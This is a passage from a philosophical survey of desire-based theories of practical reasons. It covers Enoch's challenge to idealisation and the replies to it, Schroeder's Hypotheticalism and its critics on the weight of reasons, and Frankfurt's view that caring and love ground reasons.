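Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin reply that subjectivists need not idealise in this way. As Sobel explains their approach, we can work out how well each life goes on its own, from how far the person gets what she wants in it and how strongly she wants it. We can then compare the results without anyone having to appreciate all the lives at once. This avoids the problem of the first kisses, since each kiss counts according to the desires of the person who has it. But it requires us to compare the strength of desires across very different lives,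 which is also difficult. The approach was also designed for well-being rather than for reasons for action. A person choosing what to do now needs to know which desires bear on her choice, and if she could become either a villager or a diplomat, she would have different desires in each life.

Sobel stresses that both sides still want the relevant attitudes to be accurately informed about their objects. Heathwood and Lin's reply therefore removes the need for a single mind that knows everything, but not the need to exclude desires based on a mistake.

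### Why idealise?

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) argues that subjectivists have no good reason to appeal to the desires people would have if they were better informed, rather than the desires they actually have. Someone who wants to know the time should check that her watch's batteries are charged, because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good condition is a better guide to it. But if the time were whatever her watch showed, charging the batteries could not make the watch more accurate, since any reading would be correct. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this second position, because if desires make things valuable, there is no independent truth about value for better-informed desires to track.

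A subjectivist might answer that idealisation is worthwhile because it gives the right results. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that it does. But many theories could fit our judgements about cases, and he thinks a good theory needs something else in its favour, without which the idealisation is *ad hoc*.

Lewis suggested looking at how we ordinarily justify our judgements. When people are unsure whether something would be good, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the desires that result. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps without realising it, that imagination helps them discover a value that is already there. He compares the subjectivist with an atheist who holds that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it was. Believers may consult prophets, but their reason is that they think prophets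 have access to God's will, so an atheist cannot use their practice to support a theory that leaves God out.

Enoch also argues that the considerations that make subjectivism attractive favour actual desires. Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do, and Railton thought that a person's good must be able to engage her. Both ideas concern people as they actually are. Enoch suspects that no subjectivist would have idealised if actual desires had given plausible results. Subjectivists thus have a rationale for relying on actual desires, which give implausible results, and can get better results from idealised desires only by giving up that rationale.

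Enoch makes one exception, for philosophers who think that ordinary beliefs about value are mistaken and who offer the best available replacement. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams all presented their theories roughly in this way, so the exception covers much of what Enoch was attacking. Railton may have a further answer, since Lonnie-Plus tracks facts that do not depend on him. But Enoch could then ask why those facts make clear fluids good for Lonnie. If the answer does not mention anything that Lonnie wants or would want, the theory is no longer subjectivist.

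### Wanting the thing itself

Sobel replies that information makes a desire truly about its object. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and in that sense she doesn't want the marriage she would actually have. If subjectivists hold that getting something benefits a person because she wants *it*, they have good reason to prefer desires that respond to what the thing is really like. So there is an independent truth for desires to track, about what the options would be like rather than about their value.

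Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can justify these steps without knowing which flavour will win or believing that one deserves to. He also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because it is so difficult to know what a fully informed person would want.

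Enoch claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Sobel replies that people do not usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town, for example, happily ask the locals which restaurants are good. And Williams required only that reasons be *capable* of motivating. If they always had to motivate the actual person, nobody could ever fail to be motivated by a reason she has. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

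Sobel's reply succeeds against the claim that subjectivists have no rationale at all, but it doesn't support every proposed improvement. It best supports Lewis's demand for accurate imagination and Railton's demand that Lonnie-Plus know what milk would do to Lonnie. It doesn't support the requirement that the ideal self know *everything*, since learning a theorem about prime numbers wouldn't teach Lonnie anything about milk. Brandt's rich man may understand his finances perfectly the first time he looks at them. If he needs a hundred repetitions to be cured of saving, the later ones work by habituation, not by adding to his knowledge of what he wants. Smith's requirement of coherence also needs a separate defence. A woman may know exactly what it would be like to live by the sea or near her family and want both, and making her desires more coherent would not make either of them more accurate.

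Even accurate information about an object can remove what seems to be a real desire for it. Someone who pictured in detail what happens to food in the stomach might lose interest in dinner, but it would be odd to conclude that she never really wanted dinner. Sobel's idea is also easier to apply to desires that information would remove than to desires it would create. A person who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it that could become more accurate. Sobel says butter pecan ice cream can suit him even if he doesn't want it now, because he would like it if he tried it, and pineapple could suit that person for the same reason. This is plausible, but it appeals to what a person is disposed to like rather than to what she really wants. Sobel's defence also depends on an accurate forecast of each option, so the problem of the first kisses counts directly against it. He grants that he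 has not solved that problem.

### Room for error, and a simpler view

Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends idealisation more broadly. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when rational. He takes a rational person to keep track of her surroundings and avoid acts and motives that would defeat her own background concerns. Jurjako answers Enoch by arguing that we idealise wherever things can seem different from how they are. People who laugh at a politician's quip only because they misheard the heckler's question are wrong to find it funny, but no one infers that jokes are funny independently of anybody's sense of humour. Similarly, a car can look the wrong colour under a street lamp, and we can correct the mistake in daylight, even if colours depend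 partly on how we see.

These examples show that one can make mistakes about something that depends on one's own responses, which is enough to answer Enoch's argument from the watch. Jurjako also cites surveys in which people treated some moral questions as objective and others as matters of opinion, and he takes them to undermine Enoch's assumption that ordinary practice is committed to independent values. But the surveys covered issues such as abortion, not reasons in general. The possibility of error also doesn't determine which conditions are the right ones. For colour we can appeal to daylight and normal eyesight, but we have no similarly uncontroversial standard for desires. Jurjako suggests that a person should judge her conflicting desires by the deeper concerns that make her who she is, as when someone who wants both to smoke and to stay healthy asks which matters more to her.

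Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, replies that a simpler subjectivism needs no ideal self. He imagines a traveller in a hurry who takes the shortest road, unaware that it is flooded. The traveller may have reasoned perfectly, even though the longer road would have served his aim. Likewise, the man with the petrol may reason well, but his actual desire for gin and the facts about his glass are enough to explain why he has no reason to drink.

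Reitsma adds an objection from Donald Hubin about the side effects of idealisation. Learning some fact about number theory might, through a quirk of physiology, make a person want to put pebbles in his navel, but it is hard to believe that this gives him a reason to do it now. Requiring the information to be relevant would not exclude every such case. The man with the petrol might be so frightened to learn what was in his glass that he would never want to order a drink again, but he still has a reason to get the gin he wants today.

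The simpler view can also explain many mistakes that seem to be about ends. Hubin would say the woman's disappointment in her marriage suggests that she never wanted the marriage for its own sake, but wanted something like companionship all along. Enoch asks why only such basic desires should count. Here the subjectivist can naturally answer that we want the means only for the sake of the end. Reitsma's view therefore seems preferable when the facts show only how to get what someone already wants. It seems weaker in the case of a man who has never cared about poetry but who, if he knew what it was like, would come to love it for itself, not for any pleasure or prestige it brought him. If reading a poem would serve nothing he wants now, the simpler view implies that he has no reason to start.

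## Schroeder's theory that desires explain reasons but do not set their weight

Mark Schroeder also starts from a person's actual desires rather than those of an ideal self. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he argues that desires explain which reasons people have but do not determine how much those reasons weigh. He calls the theory Hypotheticalism, after the kind of view Kant was trying to refute by arguing that morality requires a categorical imperative, a command that applies to people whatever they want.

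Schroeder designed the theory to answer two objections, which he labels "too few" and "too many". The first is that a theory on which every reason requires a desire seems to allow too few reasons. If torturing children is wrong, that seems to be a reason for anyone not to do it, including Liz, who cares nothing for morality, other people's approval or other people's pain. Yet such a theory seems to leave her without one. Schroeder treats reasons that everyone has as the central problem. Larry, who has abandoned his baby daughter and doesn't care how she is, seems to have a reason to support her that strangers lack, but Schroeder thinks it derives from a reason everyone has to make sure that any children they bring into the world have a good life.

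The "too many" objection concerns people like Schroeder's imaginary Aunt Margaret, who wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. She would have to build her own spacecraft, and it is hard to believe that she has any reason to start. His Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe murderer, and it is just as hard to believe that she has a reason to sharpen her axe. The two objections are difficult to answer together, because making reasons easier to come by helps with Liz but makes the problem worse with Margaret and Lucille.

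### Desires in the background

Many philosophers think that Ronnie's full reason to go to the party is that there will be dancing *and he likes to dance*. They assume that anything a fact needs in order to be a reason must itself be part of the reason. Schroeder points out that, on this assumption, if every reason needs a desire, no two people ever share a reason, because each person's reason includes a fact about that person's desires. Subjectivists would then be unable to answer the "too few" objection.

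Schroeder rejects the assumption because conditions don't generally work this way. A person may have to take an oath to become president, but the oath is not part of the president. Similarly, Ronnie's liking for dancing is a background condition, which explains why the dancing is a reason for him without being part of that reason. The definition in *Slaves of the Passions* comes to this:

*To be a reason for someone to do A is to be a fact that helps to explain why her doing A would promote something she desires.*

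Schroeder thinks this also fits the way people deliberate. Someone who is reasoning well thinks about her reasons, and Ronnie can reason well about the party without thinking about his own desires. Sobel doubts that this shows much. A man who thinks "there's coffee at the café" and sets off may leave out his desire for coffee only because it is too obvious, and he would not be reasoning badly if he included it. Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, argues that treating desires as background conditions does not make deliberation any less self-centred. Background conditions affect what reasons a person has, so she may take them into account. She may then treat facts about her own desires as special merely because they are hers, which Gregory finds objectionable. A subjectivist could accept this description and deny that it is a fault, but then she could not claim that Schroeder had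 removed the problem.

Schroeder's theory allows several desires to explain the same reason. Susan wants a cup of coffee, and she also wants to talk to other philosophers about an idea. Philosophers tend to gather where there is coffee. If the lounge has coffee, each desire therefore explains why that fact gives her a reason to go to the lounge, and she would still have this reason if she lost one desire but kept the other.

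Schroeder suggests that moral reasons might work like Susan's, but on a much larger scale. If *any* desire could explain why a fact is a reason to do something, everyone with desires would have that reason, and nobody could escape it by losing a particular desire. David Velleman proposed instead that there is some desire that every agent must have. Schroeder objects that moral reasons would still depend on that one desire.

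### How little an act has to do

A single fact can be a reason for everyone only if acts promote desires very easily. Schroeder argues against philosophers who hold that a desire gives reasons only for what is necessary to satisfy it. Suppose you are driving home from work, want to be there by six, and can take one of three routes. If you take Timely, you are sure to be home by six, but the drive is ugly. The other two routes are as pretty as each other, but Compromise gives you only an even chance of arriving by six, and Scenic will certainly make you late. Neither Timely nor Compromise is necessary, since the other could get you home by six. The view therefore implies that you have a reason to take one or the other, but no reason to take Timely and none to take Compromise, which is hard to believe.

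Schroeder doesn't assign strengths to the desires, but numbers make the example clearer. Suppose your desire to be home by six has strength 10 and your desire for pretty scenery has strength *s*. Proportionalism ties a reason's weight to both the strength of the desire and how much the action promotes it. One simple way to apply it is to multiply each desire's strength by the chance of satisfying it and add the results.

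| Route | Weight of reasons | If Compromise has only a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 5 + *s* | 0.1 + *s* |
| Scenic | *s* | *s* |

Compromise beats Scenic by 5, however much you care about scenery. It beats Timely if 5 + *s* is greater than 10, so you should take it if *s* is more than 5. If *s* is 6, Timely totals 10, Compromise 11 and Scenic 6. If the chance of getting home on time falls to one per cent, Compromise beats Timely only if *s* is more than 9.9. But it still beats Scenic by 0.1, and only your desire to be home by six can explain this difference. Schroeder concludes that even a tiny chance of satisfying a desire gives a reason. In the book, he holds that an act promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome at all more likely than it would be if the person did nothing.

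Schroeder uses the example of Mary, who wants new shoes, to show how many reasons a single desire might explain. A mistake about any subject could lead to other mistakes, and eventually to one that makes it harder for her to buy shoes. Her desire for shoes therefore gives her a reason not to believe any proposition unless it is true, and almost any other desire would do the same. Gregory gives a similar explanation of a reason not to murder. Suppose a man wants to get to work comfortably on a day when it may rain. Each friend with a car makes a comfortable trip a little more likely, and murderers find it harder to make friends, so he has a reason not to murder anyone.

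Even if these explanations work, they seem to provide only weak reasons. On Proportionalism, the man's reason not to murder would be like your reason to take Compromise when it has a one per cent chance, and he could outweigh it by wanting something else badly enough. Schroeder accepts that a theory with this result would not answer the "too few" objection, because the reason not to murder must be strong, and equally strong for everyone. He therefore needs to reject Proportionalism.

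### Weight as the weight a reason deserves

Proportionalism fits both the routes and Ronnie, whose reason to go to the party seems better the more he loves dancing. Schroeder suspects that subjectivists accept it mainly because they need some account of weight and this one is available. He quotes a challenge from Sarah Broadie's book on Aristotle's ethics: anyone who denies that strength of desire makes the difference must say what else does.

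Schroeder holds that a weightier reason is one that people *ought* to give more weight when they deliberate. He argues that this cannot just consist in the reason's connection with a strong desire. "Ought" seems to mean the same in "Ronnie ought to give more weight to the dancing than to the late night" as it does in "Ronnie ought to go to the party", so one account should cover both. Schroeder explains what people ought to do in terms of their reasons, and he explains how much weight they ought to give a reason in the same way.

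This is a good argument against Proportionalism as an account of what weight *is*. But a proportionalist could agree that weightier reasons are those that deserve more weight, and add that they deserve it because of the strength of the desires behind them. Schroeder recognises this weaker version of the thesis but objects that it gives the wrong results about people like Liz and Aunt Margaret. A subjectivist willing to accept those results has little reason to abandon it. Rieder (2016), in *Why I’m still a proportionalist*, argues that Proportionalism is the intuitive view for a Humean, and that Schroeder has shown neither a serious problem with it nor a better alternative. Daan Evers also defended it in *In Defence of Proportionalism* (2012), though he had earlier rejected Humean theories altogether.

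Schroeder supports his alternative with an example about belief. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle, which is a reason to believe that he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, Tim, that is a reason to give less weight to what you saw, though it is not evidence that Tom is innocent. If their mother says that Tim is in Bangkok, that is a reason to give less weight to the existence of the twin. There may be further reasons to discount her word, such as that she may be a liar, but such reasons eventually run out, and what you saw has whatever weight is left.

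The book turns this idea into a definition with two clauses. One set of reasons is weightier than another if either:

- the first set contains at least one reason and the second is empty; or
- the reasons to give the first set more weight are weightier than the reasons to give the second more weight.

Suppose Ryan is deciding whether to help Katie or finish a crossword, and has some reason to do each. Because there are reasons on both sides, the first clause does not settle the matter, so we look at the reasons for giving more weight to Katie's need and the reasons for giving more weight to the crossword. If there are some reasons to give more weight to Katie's need and none to give more weight to the crossword, the first clause applies, and Katie's need outweighs the crossword.

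But Ryan can't stand Katie, and this may give him many reasons to discount her need. Schroeder replies that these are reasons of the wrong kind. The right kind of reasons in any activity are those shared by everyone engaged in it, as all chess players have reason to follow the rules of chess. Every agent deliberates, so only reasons that every agent has can affect how much weight a consideration deserves, and Ryan's dislike does not change the weight of Katie's need. Schroeder therefore needs reasons that everyone shares to explain not only morality but also why any reason is weightier than another.

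Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, objects that personal reasons sometimes affect how much weight a reason has. He imagines choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when he likes both. He had chocolate yesterday and enjoys variety, so he has an excellent reason to give more weight to his liking for vanilla, but not everyone shares that reason. Schroeder might reply that the relevant activity is deliberating about ice cream, rather than deliberating in general. But then he would have to explain why Ryan's activity isn't deliberating about whether to help someone he can't stand. Evers thinks there may be no single correct description of what a person is doing when he deliberates.

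The definition also has technical difficulties. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) argues that it risks being vacuous, and that what deserves weight in a particular deliberation can differ from how reasons weigh in general. In *The Weight of Reasons*, Fogal and Risberg make the much simpler proposal that a reason's weight is the amount of support it provides, which they consider no more mysterious than the idea of a reason. Their account would let Schroeder drop the two clauses, but they deliberately leave open what determines how much support a fact provides, so a subjectivist would still have to choose between strength of desire and something else.

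### Reasons too weak to mention

Schroeder replies to the "too many" objection by accepting that Aunt Margaret has a reason to build her spacecraft, namely that nobody else will help her get her furniture to Mars. On Proportionalism, this would be a very good reason, because she needs the spacecraft to get what she wants, and if she wants that above all else, she ought to start work. Schroeder rejects Proportionalism, so he can say that her reason is extremely weak. He then has to explain why most people would say she has no reason at all.

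Schroeder explains this by how we talk about reasons. We usually mention reasons so that people will take them into account, so saying "there is a reason to do it" suggests that the reason is worth considering. The suggestion is stronger if the speaker doesn't say what the reason is. Weak reasons are so common that saying only that there is a reason would tell us very little unless the speaker had a good one in mind, and we expect speakers to be informative. Schroeder takes the point about informativeness from the philosopher Paul Grice.

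He tests the explanation with the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds obviously false. It sounds a little less mad once he says the reason is that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. He then adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that you would be irrational even to consider it. The claim now sounds more reasonable, as he predicted.

The example makes it plausible that we overlook very weak reasons, but it doesn't show that Margaret's reason is weak. Even a proportionalist can explain why you shouldn't eat your car, since it would be a terrible way to get iron and would frustrate nearly everything else you want. Margaret's spacecraft, by contrast, is the only way to get what she wants most. Schroeder therefore needs his account of weight to show that her reason deserves almost no attention, and he acknowledges that his defence works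 only if that account gets such results right.

McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, adds that we can't explain away every judgement that someone lacks a reason, because Schroeder's own argument relies on one such judgement, that the dancing gives Bradley no reason to go to the party. McPherson also doubts that the explanation covers desires based on false beliefs, like that of the man who mistakes petrol for gin. Even when we describe his case in full detail, he still seems to have no reason to drink. In his *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010), Schroeder answers that he could easily restrict the theory to informed desires, as long as the restriction contained nothing normative. He had left it unrestricted partly to show how much his explanation could handle.

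### Reasons for everything, or for too little

Gregory's most serious objection is about which facts count as reasons, rather than which acts they favour. The man who wants a comfortable journey to work has a reason to make friends, because friends might give him a lift. Friends would help partly because the insides of cars stay dry in the rain, and partly because the government maintains the road to his office. By Schroeder's definition, each of these facts is a reason for him to make friends. Gregory thinks it would be a mistake to call them even very weak reasons, because they are not the sort of thing that could have any weight in favour of friendship. Schroeder could require a reason to be the *complete* explanation of why an act promotes a desire, but each desire would then support far fewer reasons, and he would lose his answer to the "too few" objection.

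McPherson worries that the theory will give everyone a reason to do everything. If any chance of getting home on time is enough for a reason, then you have a reason to scratch your ear and to run in the wrong direction, since either could get you home through some strange series of events. A desire can also support believing something false, much as Schroeder thinks it gives Mary a reason to avoid mistakes. Suppose your keys are in the kitchen and you wrongly believe that Amy has them. If you also wrongly believe that Amy is in the kitchen, you will go there and find them. Bradley, too, must have some aim that dancing would help him achieve, so he would have a reason to go to the party after all. McPherson points out that this contradicts the observation Schroeder began with.

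The official definition of promotion is stricter than this, as it requires an act to make an outcome more likely than doing nothing would. Evers argues that it then yields too few reasons. He also asks what "doing nothing" means. If it means sitting still, nobody can have a reason to sit still, since sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. Likewise, if it means carrying on as before, nobody can have a reason to carry on. Whatever it means, Evers doubts that helping Katie makes him any more likely to get an ice cream or see his parents than doing something else would, and it is not enough that it might help.

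In his reply, Schroeder disowns the very loose account of promotion that McPherson attributes to him, though he admits that parts of the book suggest it and is far from sure about the official definition. He accepts that the theory needs an account loose enough to explain moral reasons but strict enough to exclude most others, and he doesn't know whether this "tightrope walk" is possible. He cannot tolerate a vast number of weak reasons, as he tolerates Aunt Margaret's. If everyone had reasons to do everything, there would always be shared reasons to give more weight to either side. Since no set of reasons would ever be empty, the definition of weight would have no base case, and no reason would outweigh any other.

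Schroeder also gives up the claim that any desire at all could support moral reasons. He agrees with Shafer-Landau's *Three problems for Schroeder's hypotheticalism* (2012) that it would be enough for everyone to have *some* desire that supports them. He now wants to explain only the reasons that all moral agents share, because young children and some animals seem to have reasons without having moral ones. One possibility he explores is that moral agents have reasons to expect certain behaviour from one another, and that each wants esteem, love or at least not to be despised. Each would then have a reason to meet the others' legitimate expectations.

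This is easier to believe than the story about lifts to work, but it brings Schroeder much closer to Velleman, as he recognises. Liz, who doesn't care what anyone thinks of her, also remains a problem. If wanting some kind of approval is part of being a moral agent, Liz is not one, and the theory no longer explains why she has a reason not to torture children. If she is a moral agent, Schroeder must find some other desire of hers that explains the reason. He hopes that several overlapping explanations will together cover everyone.

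### Ronnie on the dance floor

Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, raises a non-moral problem for the theory. The theory easily explains why Ronnie should put on his shoes, go to the party and find the dance floor, but it is harder to identify his reason to dance once he is there. Schroeder's definition requires a fact that helps explain why dancing would promote Ronnie's desire to dance, and the only candidate seems to be that by dancing he makes it the case that he dances. Nobody would give this as a reason. Schroeder suggested to Bedke that a fact might count as a trivial explanation of itself. Bedke replies that "Joe is six feet tall" doesn't explain, even trivially, why Joe is six feet tall.

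On older desire-based theories, Ronnie's reason can be that he wants to dance, or that he would enjoy it. Schroeder can appeal to enjoyment only if Ronnie has a further desire for it, and Bedke imagines a Ronnie who cares about almost nothing except dancing. Taking desires out of reasons allowed different people to share a reason, but, as the objection shows, it leaves few facts that could count as reasons to do something one wants to do for its own sake.

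### How much desires still matter

Schroeder explains what people ought to do by the weight of their reasons, that weight by further reasons, and every reason by desires. If this works, hypotheticalism keeps one attraction of subjectivism, because it accounts for all of these facts without assuming anything normative at the start.

But desires also seemed attractive because they distinguish one person's reasons from another's, and Sobel argues that in Schroeder's theory they do little to distinguish them. If people have some reason to do almost anything, what they ought to do depends almost entirely on the weight of their reasons, which their own desires no longer settle. Sobel also finds Schroeder's two standards hard to reconcile. For Schroeder, whether someone has a reason depends on what she actually wants rather than what it would be correct for her to want, but how weighty the reason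 is depends on the weight it would be correct to give it rather than the weight she actually gives it.

Sobel also argues that Schroeder can't completely avoid Proportionalism. Suppose you already have a 50% chance of getting something you want. An act that would change this to 51% promotes your desire, and one that would change it to 49% does not. You therefore have a reason to do the first and none to do the second, on any account of weight. If your existing chance were only 10%, both acts would promote your desire, and Schroeder could in principle rank the second above the first. But it would be very odd if lowering your existing chance could reverse their order. This argument supports only a ranking, not the claim that weight rises in proportion to the chance, so Schroeder could accept its conclusion without accepting all of Proportionalism. Sobel makes a similar point about strength.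 If the basic attitude is preferring one thing to another, rather than simply wanting each, then a theory based on it will naturally imply that people have more reason to pursue what they prefer.

Schroeder can accept that Ronnie's reason becomes weightier as his love of dancing grows. He denies only that all reasons behave this way. But on Schroeder's account of weight, a stronger love of dancing can add weight to Ronnie's reason only if all agents share a reason to give more weight to what they love more. Schroeder would have to explain that shared reason by desires too. If he could not, Ronnie's case would support the critics who trace even Ronnie's reason to one that does not depend on desire.

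## Frankfurt on caring and love as the source of reasons

Schroeder lets any desire, however odd, explain a reason, and relies on his account of weight to keep the odd ones from mattering. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks that most desires are unfit for this role. The word "desire" covers everything from a passing impulse to a lifelong devotion. In his view, what matters to a person depends on what she cares about and, above all, on what she loves. He began to develop this idea in the essay *The importance of what we care about* (1982) and returned to it in the book *The Reasons of Love* (2004) and in his Tanner Lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2004).

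### Wanting, accepting and caring

In the lectures, Frankfurt imagines unexpectedly having a desire to kill his beloved son. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, so Schroeder's definition implies that he has a reason to fire, though an extremely weak one. Frankfurt finds this preposterous. He thinks a desire by itself gives a person only "a problem", which is whether to accept or reject the desire.

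People can face this problem because they have desires of different orders. A first-order desire is for something such as a drink or someone's death. A second-order desire is about a first-order one, as when a man who feels envious wants to act from generosity instead. Someone who is willing to be moved by a desire "identifies" with it and gives it some place among his priorities. If he rejects the desire, he gives it no place, and it provides no reason even if it overpowers him. Accepting a desire need not involve enthusiasm or much thought, and Frankfurt says we accept most of our desires without noticing. A person is wholehearted when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, and none of his higher-order desires conflicts with it.

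Second-order desires are only more desires, so their authority needs explaining. Frankfurt answers that a person makes a desire his own by accepting it, whereas a desire he rejects merely happens to him, like a muscle spasm. This explains why the father, who is revolted by his desire to shoot, has no reason to act on it. But it also implies that a father who welcomed the same desire would have a reason to shoot.

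Accepting a desire is still not the same as caring about its object. Someone may want to flick away a crumb and be willing to act on that desire, but if it faded, she wouldn't mind or try to revive it. When people care about something, they also want to go on wanting it, at least until they get it. A woman who cares about learning Greek will feel that she has lapsed if her interest fades, and may look for ways to renew it. Caring in this sense also differs from wanting something for its own sake. In his review of *The Reasons of Love*, Quinn mentions Frankfurt's example of wanting an ice cream cone simply for the pleasure of eating it, without caring about it at all.

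It is less clear how much of this a reason requires. Frankfurt states in the lectures that a fact gives someone a reason if it suggests that an action would help her reach a goal, and an accepted desire seems to be enough for a goal. By this test, there is a trivial reason to flick the crumb. But Suikkanen, in *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, follows Korsgaard and Niko Kolodny in reading Frankfurt as basing all reasons on what people care about or love. Frankfurt's main arguments are about importance, and in them he clearly holds that caring is necessary.

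### Vitamins and the ancient Greeks

Some things clearly become important to people because they care about them. Who wins a baseball batting title matters to a fan who follows the contest, and probably not to anyone else. Frankfurt makes the much stronger claim that *nothing* is important to a person except in virtue of what she cares about.

Vitamins seem to be a counterexample. They were important to the ancient Greeks, who didn't know they existed and so couldn't have cared about them. Frankfurt replies that the Greeks did care about their health, and vitamins were important to them as a means to it. So something can be important to a person who doesn't know about it, as long as it affects something she does care about. In a footnote, he leaves open whether to include what people *would* care about if they were properly acquainted with it, and says his theory could easily absorb this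 change.

Frankfurt's reply deals with ignorance about means, but indifference to the end is a harder case for him. Unlike the Greeks, Williams's man who needs medicine doesn't care about his health. If his indifference is real, and health serves nothing else he cares about, Frankfurt has to say that the medicine is not important to him. Frankfurt can add that hardly anyone is like this, because he thinks human beings cannot help caring about their health.

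### An argument from regress

Frankfurt argues for his claim by asking how anyone could establish that something is important in itself. We can set out his argument in steps:

1. A thing is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so a thing is important only if the difference it makes is important.
3. To show that something is important, we must therefore already be able to show that some difference is important, which raises the same question again.
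4. If this went on for ever, no judgement of importance would have any basis.
5. The only thing that can bring it to an end is a fact about what the person cares about.
6. So things are important to a person only because of what she cares about.

The first four steps are plausible for anything that matters because of its effects. Rain matters to a farmer because it affects the harvest, and the harvest matters because his children need to eat. This series has to stop somewhere, but someone who believes in inherent importance can stop it at a difference that is important in itself. She might say that the difference between a day of severe pain and a day without pain is important whether or not it leads to any other difference. She would then accept that some importance must be basic and reject only step 5.

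Frankfurt would object that she has grounded one claim about importance in another. He thinks his own stopping point avoids this because what someone cares about is a "straightforwardly factual" question. But the fact that the farmer cares about his children does not by itself establish that feeding them is important. We also need the principle that whatever a person cares about is important to her. If this principle is substantive and needs no further support, then claims about importance can be basic, and his opponents may offer other basic claims. If it only defines "important to her", it is trivial, and his opponents can accept it while still asking what a person has reason to care about. The regress therefore shows that importance must have some starting point, but not that the starting point must be caring.

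Suikkanen criticises a different part of the argument. Frankfurt says that we cannot *know* whether something is important until we can tell which differences are important, and then concludes that nothing *is* important apart from what we care about. Suikkanen thinks this confuses the existence of reasons with our ability to recognise them. He gives the example of the Japanese soldiers who stayed at their posts on Pacific islands after 1945, some until the early 1970s. They dismissed as enemy propaganda all evidence that the war had ended. Given their other beliefs, they could not recognise the evidence for what it was, but it was still a reason for them to change their minds.

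The comparison exposes a gap in the argument, though Frankfurt could deny that the two cases are alike. The evidence was a reason for the soldiers because it bore on whether the war was over, which did not depend on their beliefs. Frankfurt thinks there is no similar fact about what is worth caring about. But this reply would rely on the conclusion the argument is supposed to establish. Suikkanen claims only to have shown that the argument fails and accepts that there might be a better one.

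In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt argues that the question of how one should live is circular. A person needs some standard for judging lives to ask it, but choosing a standard already answers much of the question. He calls the question "systematically inchoate" and concludes that the factual question of what one cares about must come first. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, replies that every inquiry has to begin with some assumptions. Scientists start with untested beliefs, which is a problem only if they cannot revise them later. Someone who asks how to live must likewise start from what she already cares about, but she may end up caring about something else.

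### Reasons from love

For Frankfurt, love is a kind of caring, a concern for the existence and good of what one loves, for its own sake. Its object may be a person, a country, a tradition or an ideal. He does not mean infatuation or lust, and he denies that love has to involve any particular feeling. Quinn explains how love also differs from general benevolence. Someone who simply wants to comfort people in distress can help any of them, but a lover will not accept a substitute for the person she loves, however similar. She also takes the beloved's interests as her own, so she gains when he does well and suffers when he is harmed.

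Frankfurt holds that love can begin as a response to value but, contrary to what many people think, does not have to. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and this love does not usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable. Parents can love a child in whom they see no particular merit. Socrates asked whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Soble (2005), in *Love and Value, Yet Again*, points out that philosophers have asked the same question about love and value since antiquity. Frankfurt answers that love needs no reasons but creates them. If a mother loves her son, the fact that he needs help is a reason for her to help him, and regarding it as one is part of loving him.

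Frankfurt says the same about staying alive. He rejects Williams's view that a person's projects give her a reason to go on living. He thinks most of us want projects because we are going to go on living and would rather not be bored. We can agree that a man who acted in self-defence had a reason without asking about his plans. Frankfurt believes that people love living, presumably because of natural selection, even when they do not enjoy it. Those who are so miserable that they want to die would usually prefer to end the misery and go on living.

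Kolodny thinks there are reasons for love. *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"* (2007) explains that, on his view, one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her. This fits Frankfurt's favourite example at least as well as Frankfurt's own view does. A father's reason to love his daughter is that she is his daughter, so he needn't think her more gifted than other children. Kolodny's view also avoids a well-known problem for theories on which people love each other for their good qualities, which Los Angeles Review of Books' *Seeing Through Love* calls "trading up". If I love a friend for her wit, it seems that I should transfer my love to anyone who is wittier. On Kolodny's view I have no reason to do so, because a wittier stranger does not share my history with my friend.

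Kolodny's view also applies to Larry, the man in Schroeder's example who abandoned his baby daughter and does not care how she is. If being her father is a reason to love her, Larry has a reason that does not come from anything he loves. Frankfurt could reply that fatherhood often causes love without justifying it, and he warns that people mistake the causes of their love for reasons. Some cases also do not fit Kolodny's proposal easily. Soble quotes Frankfurt's remark that one may love a woman from a distance when she doesn't know one exists, and a person can love an ideal without having a shared history with it. These cases suggest that relationships are not the only basis for love, but they don't show that Larry's indifference is beyond criticism.

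Soble tests Frankfurt's view by applying it to hatred. Suppose a man hates his neighbour, admits she has done nothing to deserve it, and says she is hateful to him only because he hates her. We would think something was wrong with him and try to help him get over it. If hatred is answerable to reasons, it would be surprising if love were not. A defender of Frankfurt might say that groundless hatred troubles us because it does harm, while groundless love usually does good. But the man's hatred would make no sense to us even if he never acted on it.

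Suikkanen also asks how an attitude that we have no reason to adopt could provide reasons once we have adopted it. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and it seems especially objectionable if people can create reasons at will. Frankfurt can answer that nobody can love at will. Suikkanen thinks this does not help, because he does not see why an attitude should be able to create reasons just because we cannot control it.

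### What we cannot help caring about

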